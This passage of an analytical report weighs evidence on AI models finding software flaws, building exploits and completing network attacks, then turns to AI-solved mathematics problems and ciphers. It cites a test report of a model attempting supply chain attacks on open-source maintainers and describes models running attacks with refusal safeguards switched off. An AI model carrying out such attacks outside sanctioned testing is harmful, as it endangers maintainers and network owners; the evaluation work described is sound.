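Other searches suggest that different models find some of the same bugs. When Cloudflare ran other leading models in the same testing software as Mythos Preview, they found "a fair number" of the same bugs. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a researcher who used Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, a downloadable model, to reproduce published discoveries and find new flaws. The new flaws are better evidence than the reproductions, because the researcher couldn't have steered the models towards known answers.

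According to Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, the April 2026 OpenSSL release credited Anthropic with one vulnerability, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier using widely available models. Fort also counts five credits to AISLE in that release, but the difference may reflect how much each company searched OpenSSL as well as how capable its system is.

### A Kerberos flaw from 2007

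Either a weaker or a stronger model might also find a flaw because it has seen something like it before. Carlini and colleagues used zero-days to rule out memory, and concluded that a model's discovery of one "must be genuine". They had reason to worry about memory, because Mythos Preview sometimes cited published walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit known Linux flaws.

The FreeBSD flaw is a difficult case for this argument because it closely resembles a flaw that had already been published. Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (September 2007) described an overflow in the login system Kerberos. The advisory printed the faulty line, which copies the sender's credentials into a fixed-size buffer. FreeBSD's faulty function contains an identical line, and the two functions have almost the same name.

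FreeBSD added the line after the Kerberos flaw was public. According to an August 2008 entry in the *History log of /freebsd/include/rpc/rpcsec_gss.h*, the new authentication code was adapted from an old University of Michigan implementation. The kernel version followed on 3 November (Rabson, 2008, *svn commit*). The developer who fixed the FreeBSD flaw traced it to that change (markj, 2026, *rpcsec_gss*), which confirms that it was 17 years old.

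The related flaw also suggests a baseline that needs far less computation than any language model. At any time after November 2008, somebody could have searched FreeBSD's code for the exact line in the 2007 advisory and found this one in seconds, but apparently nobody thought to look there. Its long survival is therefore better evidence of neglect than of difficulty. Carlini was uneasy about how simple the flaw was. In his 19 March 2026 report to FreeBSD, reproduced in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, he wrote that "this feels like something that would have been caught".

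FreeBSD (2026) announced the flaw on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The credit didn't include a model version, so critics wondered whether Opus 4.6 had found the flaw. Carlini later confirmed by email that Mythos Preview had found it, according to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026). He added that Anthropic had presented the case mainly to show the model writing an exploit, which AISLE's test of detection didn't cover.

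The same article calls the discovery "just retrieval" from training data but doesn't test this. The model had probably seen the Kerberos advisory or its fix, since both had been public for 18 years. But copying data without checking its length is also one of the first mistakes a security student learns about, and Fort's small models explained the flaw by calculating how many bytes were left. Carlini's report to FreeBSD doesn't mention the Kerberos flaw, but this is only weak evidence against retrieval, because he wrote the report himself and a model can use a pattern without naming its source.

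### Recall, known patterns and new reasoning

*Recall* means reproducing something already written about this particular flaw. *Transfer* means recognising a known kind of mistake in a new place. *New reasoning* means working out from the code that something can go wrong, without a known example that points to it. If nobody had described the flaw publicly, Anthropic's argument rules out recall but not transfer.

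Finding a flaw by transfer is still a real discovery, and human researchers do it all the time. But a model that depends on transfer should do well where many similar flaws have been published and badly where few have. Schneier on Security made a related prediction in April, that Mythos would be weakest on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices and regional banking systems.

A tester could separate the three explanations by changing the code:

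| Change to the code | Recall | Transfer | New reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and layout, same flaw | misses it | finds it | finds it |
| Familiar line, made safe by a check | false alarm | possible false alarm | no alarm |
| Flaw that follows only from invented rules | misses it | misses it | finds it |

Fort's test on repaired code is an example of the second row. The 12 false alarms suggest that several of the small models were responding to how the code looked, though the prompt may have encouraged them. For the last row, a tester could invent a message format with two rules that conflict in one rare case, then plant a flaw that depends on the conflict.

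None of these changes would show whether the 2007 advisory in particular had helped. To test that, a developer could train a small model twice, once with every mention of the Kerberos flaw removed from the data, and compare how often each version finds the FreeBSD flaw. The code has been reused so widely that removing every copy would be difficult.

### Benchmarks that memory can't spoil

The published flaws are becoming less useful for baseline comparisons. The FreeBSD flaw has been public since 26 March 2026, so a model trained on later data may reproduce it from its training data. Testers can work around this in several ways, but each has a weakness.

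Using code written after a model's training data ends ensures that the model hasn't seen that code, but new code can contain old mistakes. FreeBSD's module would have counted as new in November 2008, although its faulty line had appeared in an advisory a year earlier.

Testers can also use flaws that are still secret. Before the 26-year-old FreeBSD memory error became public, Fort gave the file containing it to six models, so none could have recalled a report of it. They found the error in 17 of 19 runs. But GPT-5.4-nano had originally discovered the error, so a small model was already known to be able to find it. Fort also tried nano-analyzer on 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had discovered, and it reliably detected only a handful. Some were beyond every model tested.

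Planted flaws avoid that selection, because the tester decides what to hide and knows the complete answer. They also let the tester measure false alarms, provided the program has no other flaws that a model might correctly report. However, a planted flaw may be more obvious than a natural one. An alternative that takes little work is to pair a real flaw with its repaired version. When clearbluejar gave such a pair to five local model set-ups, four told the versions apart. The fifth raised a false alarm on the repaired code, then judged it correctly in all six repeats.

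A benchmark with known answers can still mislead if it tests or scores systems differently. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th of 17 set-ups at finding flaws that let one user open another user's records. A downloadable model did better for $4.29 a run. But Semgrep used a language model to judge Mythos's answers and a fixed matching rule for the others, and it ran Mythos in a product configured to look for many kinds of flaw. Mythos's low rank may therefore reflect how it was tested and scored as much as the model itself.

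Testing models on a frozen snapshot of a program is closer to a real search. Each model examines the same version, and the testers wait to see which flaws other people disclose. The May scan of curl was an accidental test of this kind, and it found one of at least 28 flaws that later became public. The score depends on what other people find afterwards, so a correct report of a flaw nobody else notices would look like a false alarm until someone checked it.

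Companies can already prove what their models found before the flaws became public. In April, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of several reports on flaws that were still secret. A hash is a short code calculated from a text that can be published without revealing the text. Once Anthropic releases one of these reports, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A hash of one successful report doesn't show how many others were wrong, so a fair snapshot test would need each company to publish a hash of its complete list of findings at the start.

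## Building exploits and completing attacks as measures of risk

A flaw does no harm until an attacker uses it, for example to run their own commands or copy a customer database. The ability to build working exploits is therefore better evidence of risk than the number of flaws found. The ability to complete an attack on a whole network is better evidence still, because one exploit often gives an attacker only a foothold.

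Finders usually demonstrate a flaw with a proof of concept, an input that makes the program fail as predicted. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this shows only that someone can trigger the flaw, not that an attacker could do harm with it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. A count of findings would have included all of them, but after several thousand scans the model had not turned any into a successful remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence.

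Trying to build an exploit can also show that a flaw is worse than it looks. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they might have dismissed the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw after reading the code, because a standard defence normally stops that kind of attack. The model's working exploit showed that the defence didn't cover the faulty function.

OpenAI uses a similar distinction in its safety policy. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. Finding many old bugs without exploiting any of them would not meet either condition.

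### 181 exploits from four bugs

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Mythos Preview, to find crashes in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web pages' code. Mozilla fixed the flaws in version 148, and Anthropic then tested whether its models could turn the crashes into exploits. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

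*Firefox 147*, a summary of results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, explains what those numbers measure. Each model started from 50 categories of crash and had five tries at each, or 250 in total. A try succeeded if the model copied a secret file, which a web page's code should never be able to do. The 181 exploits are therefore successful tries, a rate of 72.4%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

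Mythos Preview's 181 successes used four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 relied on one. When Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. If every category had been a separate bug, and each attempt could use only its own category's bug, those two bugs could have accounted for at most ten successes. The model must therefore have been able to use them from most of the starting points.

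Mythos Preview was still clearly better. Without the two easiest bugs, Opus 4.6 had almost no full successes, and Mythos Preview made at least partial progress in 85% of tries, compared with under 8% for Opus 4.6. But "181 to 2" makes the difference look broader than it was, because most of it came from two bugs that Mythos Preview could exploit reliably and Opus 4.6 almost never could.

Anthropic also made the target easier than a real browser. The test program imitated the Firefox process that runs a web page, but lacked the sandbox and other defences around it. A success in the test is therefore only part of a full browser attack, such as the three-flaw Chrome chain for which Google paid $250,000.

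### Ten targets at the top of the ladder

Anthropic compared three Claude models on about 7,000 entry points, using a five-tier scale to grade how much control each model gained over a program. The lowest tier is a basic crash, and the highest is complete control over what the program does next.

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | about 250–275 | 1 | 0 |
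| Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many low-tier crashes as the older models. It also reached the top tier on ten separate, fully patched targets, which none of the older models did. A crash count alone could suggest steady progress and would miss the change that matters most to an attacker.

Those ten are still only about 1.6% of the crashes that Mythos Preview caused, and 0.14% of the entry points. We can't tell how many of the other crashes a more persistent attacker could use, because some crashes can't lead to anything worse, and one run per entry point gave the model little chance to improve on a first result.

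### What $1.2 million bought in Linux

*OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel for 30 hours in mid-October 2026. Copies of the model picked out security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach and searched it for flaws. They tried to trigger each suspected flaw on an isolated test system, then tried to build an exploit, and then wrote a patch. Human researchers review the results before OpenAI reports them to Linux's maintainers.

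The exploits let somebody with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it, which is called local privilege escalation. Dividing the total bill of $1,213,430 by the number of flaws at each stage gives:

| Stage | Flaws | Share of the previous stage | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 | | $526 |
| Reproduced | 1,724 | 75% | $704 |
| Full-control exploits | 948 | 55% | $1,280 |

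The exploit conversion rate is the share of attempted vulnerabilities for which a system produces a working exploit. Here it is 948 of 1,724, or 55%. For another 291 flaws, the model showed how an attacker could read protected information, and counting those as successes would raise the rate to 72%. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the 948 flaws are distinct, so this total, unlike the Firefox one, doesn't count the same bug many times.

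The $1,280 is an average over the cost of the whole run, including failed candidates, unlike the $50 for the OpenBSD flaw. But OpenAI's bill is in API credits, the price it charges for using its models, so it excludes the cost of the staff who built the system and review its output. It also includes searching for flaws and writing patches, neither of which an attacker would need to pay for if the flaw was already public.

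The system found all of these flaws itself, but a third were already being discussed publicly, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). OpenAI can't present those as new discoveries, however old the flaws are. An exploit for one is just as dangerous as an exploit for a secret flaw, and attackers who have read the discussions already know where to look. The overlap also suggests that many people are searching the same code effectively, unless the model learned of the flaws from those discussions.

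The title of OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* is premature. The model generated patches for the 948 flaws, but a patch closes a path only once the maintainers accept it and the machine's owner installs it.

### Why conversion rates differ

In other tests, Mythos Preview's conversion rate ranged from 17% to over 50%. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 as potentially exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of those. One of the two exploits the team described in detail took under a day and cost under $2,000 to build.

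Cheng and colleagues report two academic tests. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects, and allows two hours for each flaw.

| Test | Model | Flaws attempted | Exploits | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Linux flaws | Mythos Preview | 40 | over 20 | over 50% |
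| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | 41 | 21 | 51% |
| ExploitGym | Mythos Preview | 898 | 157 | 17% |
| OpenAI's Linux run | unreleased model | 1,724 | 948 | 55% |

These rates depend heavily on who chose the flaws. On the Linux list, Mythos Preview discarded 60 flaws before it started. If those count as failures, its rate could be as low as about 20%, close to its result on ExploitGym, where it couldn't choose the flaws. OpenAI's system also selected its flaws, by looking in code that ordinary users can reach. The 55% therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's model is three times as good as Mythos Preview was on ExploitGym.

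The ExploitBench total also depends on the number of tries, because it counts a flaw if the model succeeded in any of six trials. Three of those trials included prompts to use the model's full allowance. No other model in that comparison produced a complete exploit under the same conditions. Opus 4.6 managed 15 of the 898 on ExploitGym, or under 2%.

Cheng and colleagues also measured exploits by the amount of money stolen. They gave models 12 smart contracts (programs that hold funds on a blockchain) that real attackers had robbed since the start of 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. A dollar total sounds closer to harm than a percentage does, but it depends on how much money each contract held. An easy theft from a contract holding a lot adds more than a difficult theft from one holding little.

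### An attack on a whole network

After exploiting one machine, an attacker still has much to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well models can carry out the rest of an attack using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

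AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

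The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. All 12 runs succeeded, so there were no failed attempts to add to that cost. A model that succeeded less than about 78% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than that. But all the runs were on the same network, so they don't show how often it would succeed on a different one.

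Three conditions made the attack easier:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- Nobody was defending the network, so the models could make as much noise as they liked.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that this access and the lack of defenders weren't enough to make the network easy to attack. The two stronger models might still have failed without those advantages. A real attacker would have to get equivalent access some other way, such as by stealing an employee's password, and might be caught doing it.

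Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, provides a partial check on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none in the top category, "elite". It improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in every category except elite, where GPT-5.6 Sol also solved none. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so even labels meant to describe difficulty may not match what is difficult for a model.

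### Who can use the capability

The same capability poses very different risks depending on who has it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. OpenAI tests its released models without the safeguards that apply to its customers. Neither kind of control works for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The Decoder notes that such models are also much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

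Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time. In July 2026, AISI put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. Epoch AI also found that the lag in general ability averaged four months in the first part of 2026. Open-weight models therefore seem to lag further in cybersecurity than in general ability, though these estimates rest on different tests.

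If a lag of six to seven months held, an open-weight match for Mythos Preview would have been due in October or November 2026, and one for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, would be due in May or June 2027. AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released in mid-July, scored well below the newest closed models in a joint British and American test, according to Aspen Digital, but beat an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available within six to twelve months, or by May 2027 at the latest.

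Risk depends on attackers' skill as well as their access. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. If that is typical, the model enables attacks by people who previously couldn't carry them out, as well as making existing attackers faster.

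### Exposed machines and slow patches

All 948 of OpenAI's Linux exploits require the attacker to be able to run programs on the machine already. That is much easier on a server that hundreds of customers share than on a machine that only its owner uses. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, made a similar distinction for Copy Fail, another Linux flaw of the same kind. It put machines that run many customers' programs on one kernel in the highest priority class, and recommended the normal patching schedule for machines dedicated to one customer.

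Patching speed decides how long a flaw stays useful. Turning a public patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, according to Carlini and colleagues, and a model can now do it much faster. Suppose it used to take 21 days and now takes one. The table shows the share of machines that are still unpatched when the exploit is ready, if the same fraction of the remaining machines gets the patch each day:

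| Time for half the machines to get the patch | Exploit takes 21 days | Exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.8% | 79% |
| 30 days | 62% | 98% |
| 1 year | 96% | 99.8% |

Owners who patch quickly lose the most protection when attackers build exploits faster. Those who patch within days used to be almost entirely safe from an attacker who started with the public fix, but now most of them would be briefly exposed. Owners who take a year, as with much server firmware, were already exposed. The different danger for them is that their machines will still be unpatched when open-weight models catch up.

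### The case that the tests overstate risk

Most of these tests remove something a real attacker would have to overcome. The Firefox test had no sandbox, the main ExploitGym results come from runs with security defences switched off, and Zero Energy had no defenders. In the academic tests, the model also receives the flaw and, on ExploitBench, the patch that fixes it. An attacker who starts with only a company's name has to work out what software it runs and which flaws it hasn't fixed.

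An exploit that works in the laboratory may also fail elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues say that their Linux exploits would probably not work on a kernel rebuilt with different settings. Attackers often get only one attempt before a crash gives them away, so they need exploits that work reliably on machines they can't inspect.

Mythos Preview's failures support this case. It failed at the remote Linux attacks, and it couldn't build a working exploit for a flaw it had found in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. Both targets are among the most valuable to an attacker, and both had their full defences in place. Models have improved since, but GPT-6 Astra failed every elite challenge, so some real targets were still too hard for it.

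### The case that they understate it

A conversion rate that looks low for a benchmark can be high enough for an attacker, who can choose targets and needs only one success. If a machine has ten unpatched flaws, and a model can exploit each with the 17% probability from ExploitGym, the chance that at least one exploit works is about 85%, assuming that the flaws are typical and the attempts independent.

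ExploitGym also scores some successful attacks as failures. Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the 898 targets, but only 157 count as successes because in the other 69 it didn't use the flaw the testers had intended. That is the right rule for measuring whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but it makes no difference to the machine's owner which flaw the attacker used.

In most of these tests, the models worked alone, usually with a limit on time or the number of steps. Real attackers can help a model when it gets stuck and can let it run for weeks. In one case, Anthropic's researchers worked with Mythos Preview to extend a browser exploit past the sandbox, a defense that the Firefox test left out. The resulting exploit let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel just by getting a user to visit a web page.

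Results also go out of date quickly. In May, Mythos Preview's score of 21 out of 41 on ExploitBench was far ahead of every other model's. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by the time OpenAI released it. Some of the gain could come from memory, because the flaws and their fixes are public. Even so, the test can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

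Which case is stronger depends on the victim. A bank with a security team watching its network around the clock has a defence that AISI's range didn't include, so it can infer little from the $168 figure about what an attack would cost. A small firm may have nobody watching, and for that firm the range's lack of defenders is realistic. In response to the result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

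## Age and fame of unsolved problems in mathematics and codebreaking

Decades without a solution can be stronger evidence of difficulty for a mathematics problem than 27 years without discovery is for a software bug. Nobody knows a bug exists until somebody finds it, so there is no record of failed attempts to find it. An open problem is a published question, and people who fail to solve it often publish related results, such as a weaker theorem or an argument that a popular method can't work. Readers can use those papers to judge how much competent effort has gone into the problem.

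But most open problems have no such record. Mathematicians pose far more questions than they have time to work on, so the age of a problem posed in 1960 doesn't show whether three generations of specialists have failed to solve it or nobody has worked on it since.

### How long conjectures stay open

A conjecture is a statement that somebody has proposed as true but nobody has proved. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, looked up the dates of 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia. By January 2012, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 of them, and 84 were still open. The simplest curve that fitted the data gives every conjecture a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, which implies an average wait of 100 years.

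On that curve, 61% of conjectures stay open for at least 50 years and 45% for at least 80, so half a century is an ordinary age for a well-known conjecture. On the similar curve for software vulnerabilities, which has an average of about four years, only one flaw in 700 lasts beyond 27 years.

Hisano and Sornette put little weight on the exact figure. Several other curves fitted about as well. The number of new conjectures had also tripled every 55 years, roughly in line with the world's population, so the number of people trying to solve them had presumably grown too. They also suspected that the list left out many conjectures settled within a few years or decades, because people usually list a conjecture only if it has resisted attempts to settle it or is very important. The true average wait is therefore probably much shorter than 100 years.

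A program becomes famous because many people use it, whereas a conjecture often becomes famous because good mathematicians have failed to prove it. When a conjecture is famous for that reason, its fame is some evidence that it is difficult.

The study also shows how easily such curves mislead. It gave a 41% chance that P versus NP, the central question of theoretical computer science and still an open problem, would be settled by 2024. That matches what a 1% annual rate gives for the 53 years since 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But under a constant rate, the years already passed don't affect the chance of a future solution, so for a problem still open in 2012, the chance over the next 12 years is only about 11%.

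### Ten open problems with published answers

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, and offered prizes of $10 to thousands of dollars for some of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Thomas Bloom began collecting the questions on a website in 2023 because he had trouble tracking which ones were solved. Some are important and many are obscure, but all carry Erdős's famous name.

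In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems that had "all been open for decades". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom, whose site listed the problems as open, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

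Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, the mathematicians who ran the searches, accurately reported in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that they had found published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others. At the end of that month, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Sawhney and Sellke added that Erdős's questions were scattered across so many sources that mathematicians had wasted effort on ones already answered.

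Finding these papers was useful, but the age of the ten problems measured only how long the site's users, and often everyone else, had overlooked a paper, and had nothing to do with how hard the problems were to solve.

The same mistake happened again within weeks. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted a solution to problem 333, which he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that the site listed as open. The team addressed 13 of them. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine forgotten ones, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five new and eight forgotten, so even specialists disagree about what was new.

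Other collections have similar errors. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a list of open research problems, dropped a group theory question after a review found the answer in the literature. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys papers in which AI helped with open problems. The oldest entry in its table of full resolutions is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, posed in 1913. Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948, so an AI-assisted proof in 2026 can't have been the first.

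Only 92 of the 329 problems for which the survey gives a date go back to before 2000, and 36 were new in 2026. An announcement is more likely to mention one of the older problems.

### New proofs, mostly of neglected problems

Barreto and Price resolved Erdős problem 728, a question about divisibility, on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the solution, and a system called Aristotle turned it into a proof that a computer could check. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum member known for finding earlier solutions then searched the literature and found none, but notes that no search can rule one out.

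A community website keeps a register of AI's contributions to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* gives two slightly different counts for each kind:

| Contribution | Count |
|---|---|
| AI with little human help, no comparable literature found | 57–61 |
| AI with little human help, comparable literature found afterwards | 24–25 |
| AI with little human help, building on known literature | 37–38 |
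| People and AI working together | 116–132 |
| Literature search with AI | 77–84 |

The first two rows cover cases where nobody knew of comparable work beforehand. In about 30% of these cases, someone later found comparable work. The true share is probably higher, because some relevant papers will not have been found yet.

Most of the new proofs seem to have come from problems that few people had tried. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took part in much of this work, said AI models are very good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit", a task he described as tedious and thankless for people (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

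The website's history supports him. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI contributed much, the site changed 111 problems from open to solved. That is about 67 a year, or roughly 10% of the number open in October 2025. Hisano and Sornette estimated a rate one-tenth as high for famous conjectures. Some of the 111 had older solutions that users rediscovered. Either way, putting the questions in one place was enough to settle many of them, which would be surprising if they had all resisted serious effort.

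A reputation for being unsolved may discourage attempts. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problem as easier than it was.

Successes alone can't show how capable the models are, because many failed AI attempts go unreported. People and companies have little reason to report that their tool made no progress on an open problem. Tao called the results scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures". In a January post, Tao (2026) called the bias against reporting negative results one of the biggest obstacles to estimating AI's success rate.

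A few projects do report their failures. In May, another DeepMind team announced that its best agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If that means $300 for every problem attempted, each solution cost about $11,800.

In August 2026, Epoch AI fixed a set of 68 open Erdős problems, with a default budget of $300 per attempt. Epoch AI (2026) reports that people and AI systems have since solved 17 of them, all after the training cutoffs of the models it had tested by late October, so those models couldn't have remembered the answers. The site's earlier rate of 10% a year would have produced two or three solutions in four months. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI chose the problems, but the rate had clearly risen. Epoch AI says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies,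 which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

### A conjecture that most people believed

The most important of these results came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics distant from the problem, to find an arrangement with more such pairs than Erdős had thought possible. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

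This problem was famous in its own right, and its 80 years are much better evidence of difficulty than the age of number 728. They still overstate how much effort went into finding a counterexample, because mathematicians generally believed the conjecture was true and were unlikely to spend years trying to disprove it. Only published attempts to disprove the conjecture count as evidence of that effort, just as a fuzzer's inputs count only if they could have triggered the flaw. Once the counterexample was public, human mathematicians improved on it within weeks.

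### Three problems that people had attacked for years

Later in 2026, AI systems settled several problems with a long record of human effort. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP. In 2010 Arora, Barak and Steurer published an unexpectedly fast algorithm for unique games, which was evidence against the conjecture. In 2018 Khot, Minzer and Safra completed the proof of a weaker version, which was evidence in its favour.

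That history lets an expert say what is new about a proof. In Scott Aaronson's October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. If nobody has tried a problem before, there are no failed methods to compare the successful one with.

The invariant subspace problem has a similar history. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a linear way. A rotation of ordinary space keeps its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on the standard infinite-dimensional space has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones. Lomonosov proved in 1973 that a large class of operators have one, while Enflo and Read built operators without one in more general spaces. In 2023 Enflo posted a proof that every bounded operator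 on the standard space has one.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a counterexample found by its model Claude, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. The paper is five pages long, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. That length is a poor guide to how long the proof took to find. Several of the best people in the field had looked for a proof or a counterexample for decades without success.

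The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a less clear case. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that a list of conditions all hold. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. Schöning's 1999 method takes about 1.334^*n*, and Hertli reduced that to about 1.308^*n* in 2011. The hypothesis held that the base could not be reduced below some number above 1. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with algorithms that, for every *c* above 1, take fewer than *c*^*n* steps once *n* is large enough.

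Most researchers had treated the hypothesis as a reasonable assumption and used it to show that other problems were hard. Few tried to refute it directly. But a fast enough algorithm for any of those other problems would also have refuted it, so everyone who looked for one was indirectly trying to refute the hypothesis. The total effort was large, though nobody could say how much of it had a chance of succeeding.

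Lance Fortnow's October post *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that researchers found simpler proofs within days, so much of the difficulty may have been knowing that a refutation existed and roughly where to look. Anthropic's model had found its core algorithm ten days before OpenAI released its refutation. Two companies reached the same result in one month after people had missed it for more than 25 years, which suggests that the problem was hard for human researchers but well within the abilities of the strongest models.

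In the survival model used earlier for bugs, published attempts set a lower bound on how much relevant search a problem has received. They also complicate the model, because partial results can make the problem easier for later researchers. An AI system trained on the literature starts from those results, so earlier researchers deserve some of the credit for any solution it finds.

The age of an open problem will be harder to interpret from now on. Tao wrote in September that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A problem posed in 2027 and still open a year later may have had more work done on it than one that sat in a journal for 50 years. People outside the AI companies won't know how much work was done if the companies don't publish their failures.

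### Ciphers that nobody had tried

A cipher's age is weak evidence of its difficulty if few people have tried to break it. In 1809 one of Napoleon's generals received a coded letter about the positions of French and allied troops. It lay ignored in an online archive until Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, decrypted it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in six hours. Church said he needed to learn very little about codebreaking to do it. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report, the task could have taken weeks without digital tools.

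Church also explained why nobody had done it. The traditional methods work but are laborious, and historians "have more important problems to solve", so many ciphers get no attention. If a cipher takes three weeks of skilled work to solve on average, and people have spent one week on it since 1809, it has a 72% chance of still being unsolved, and its age of 217 years doesn't affect that figure.

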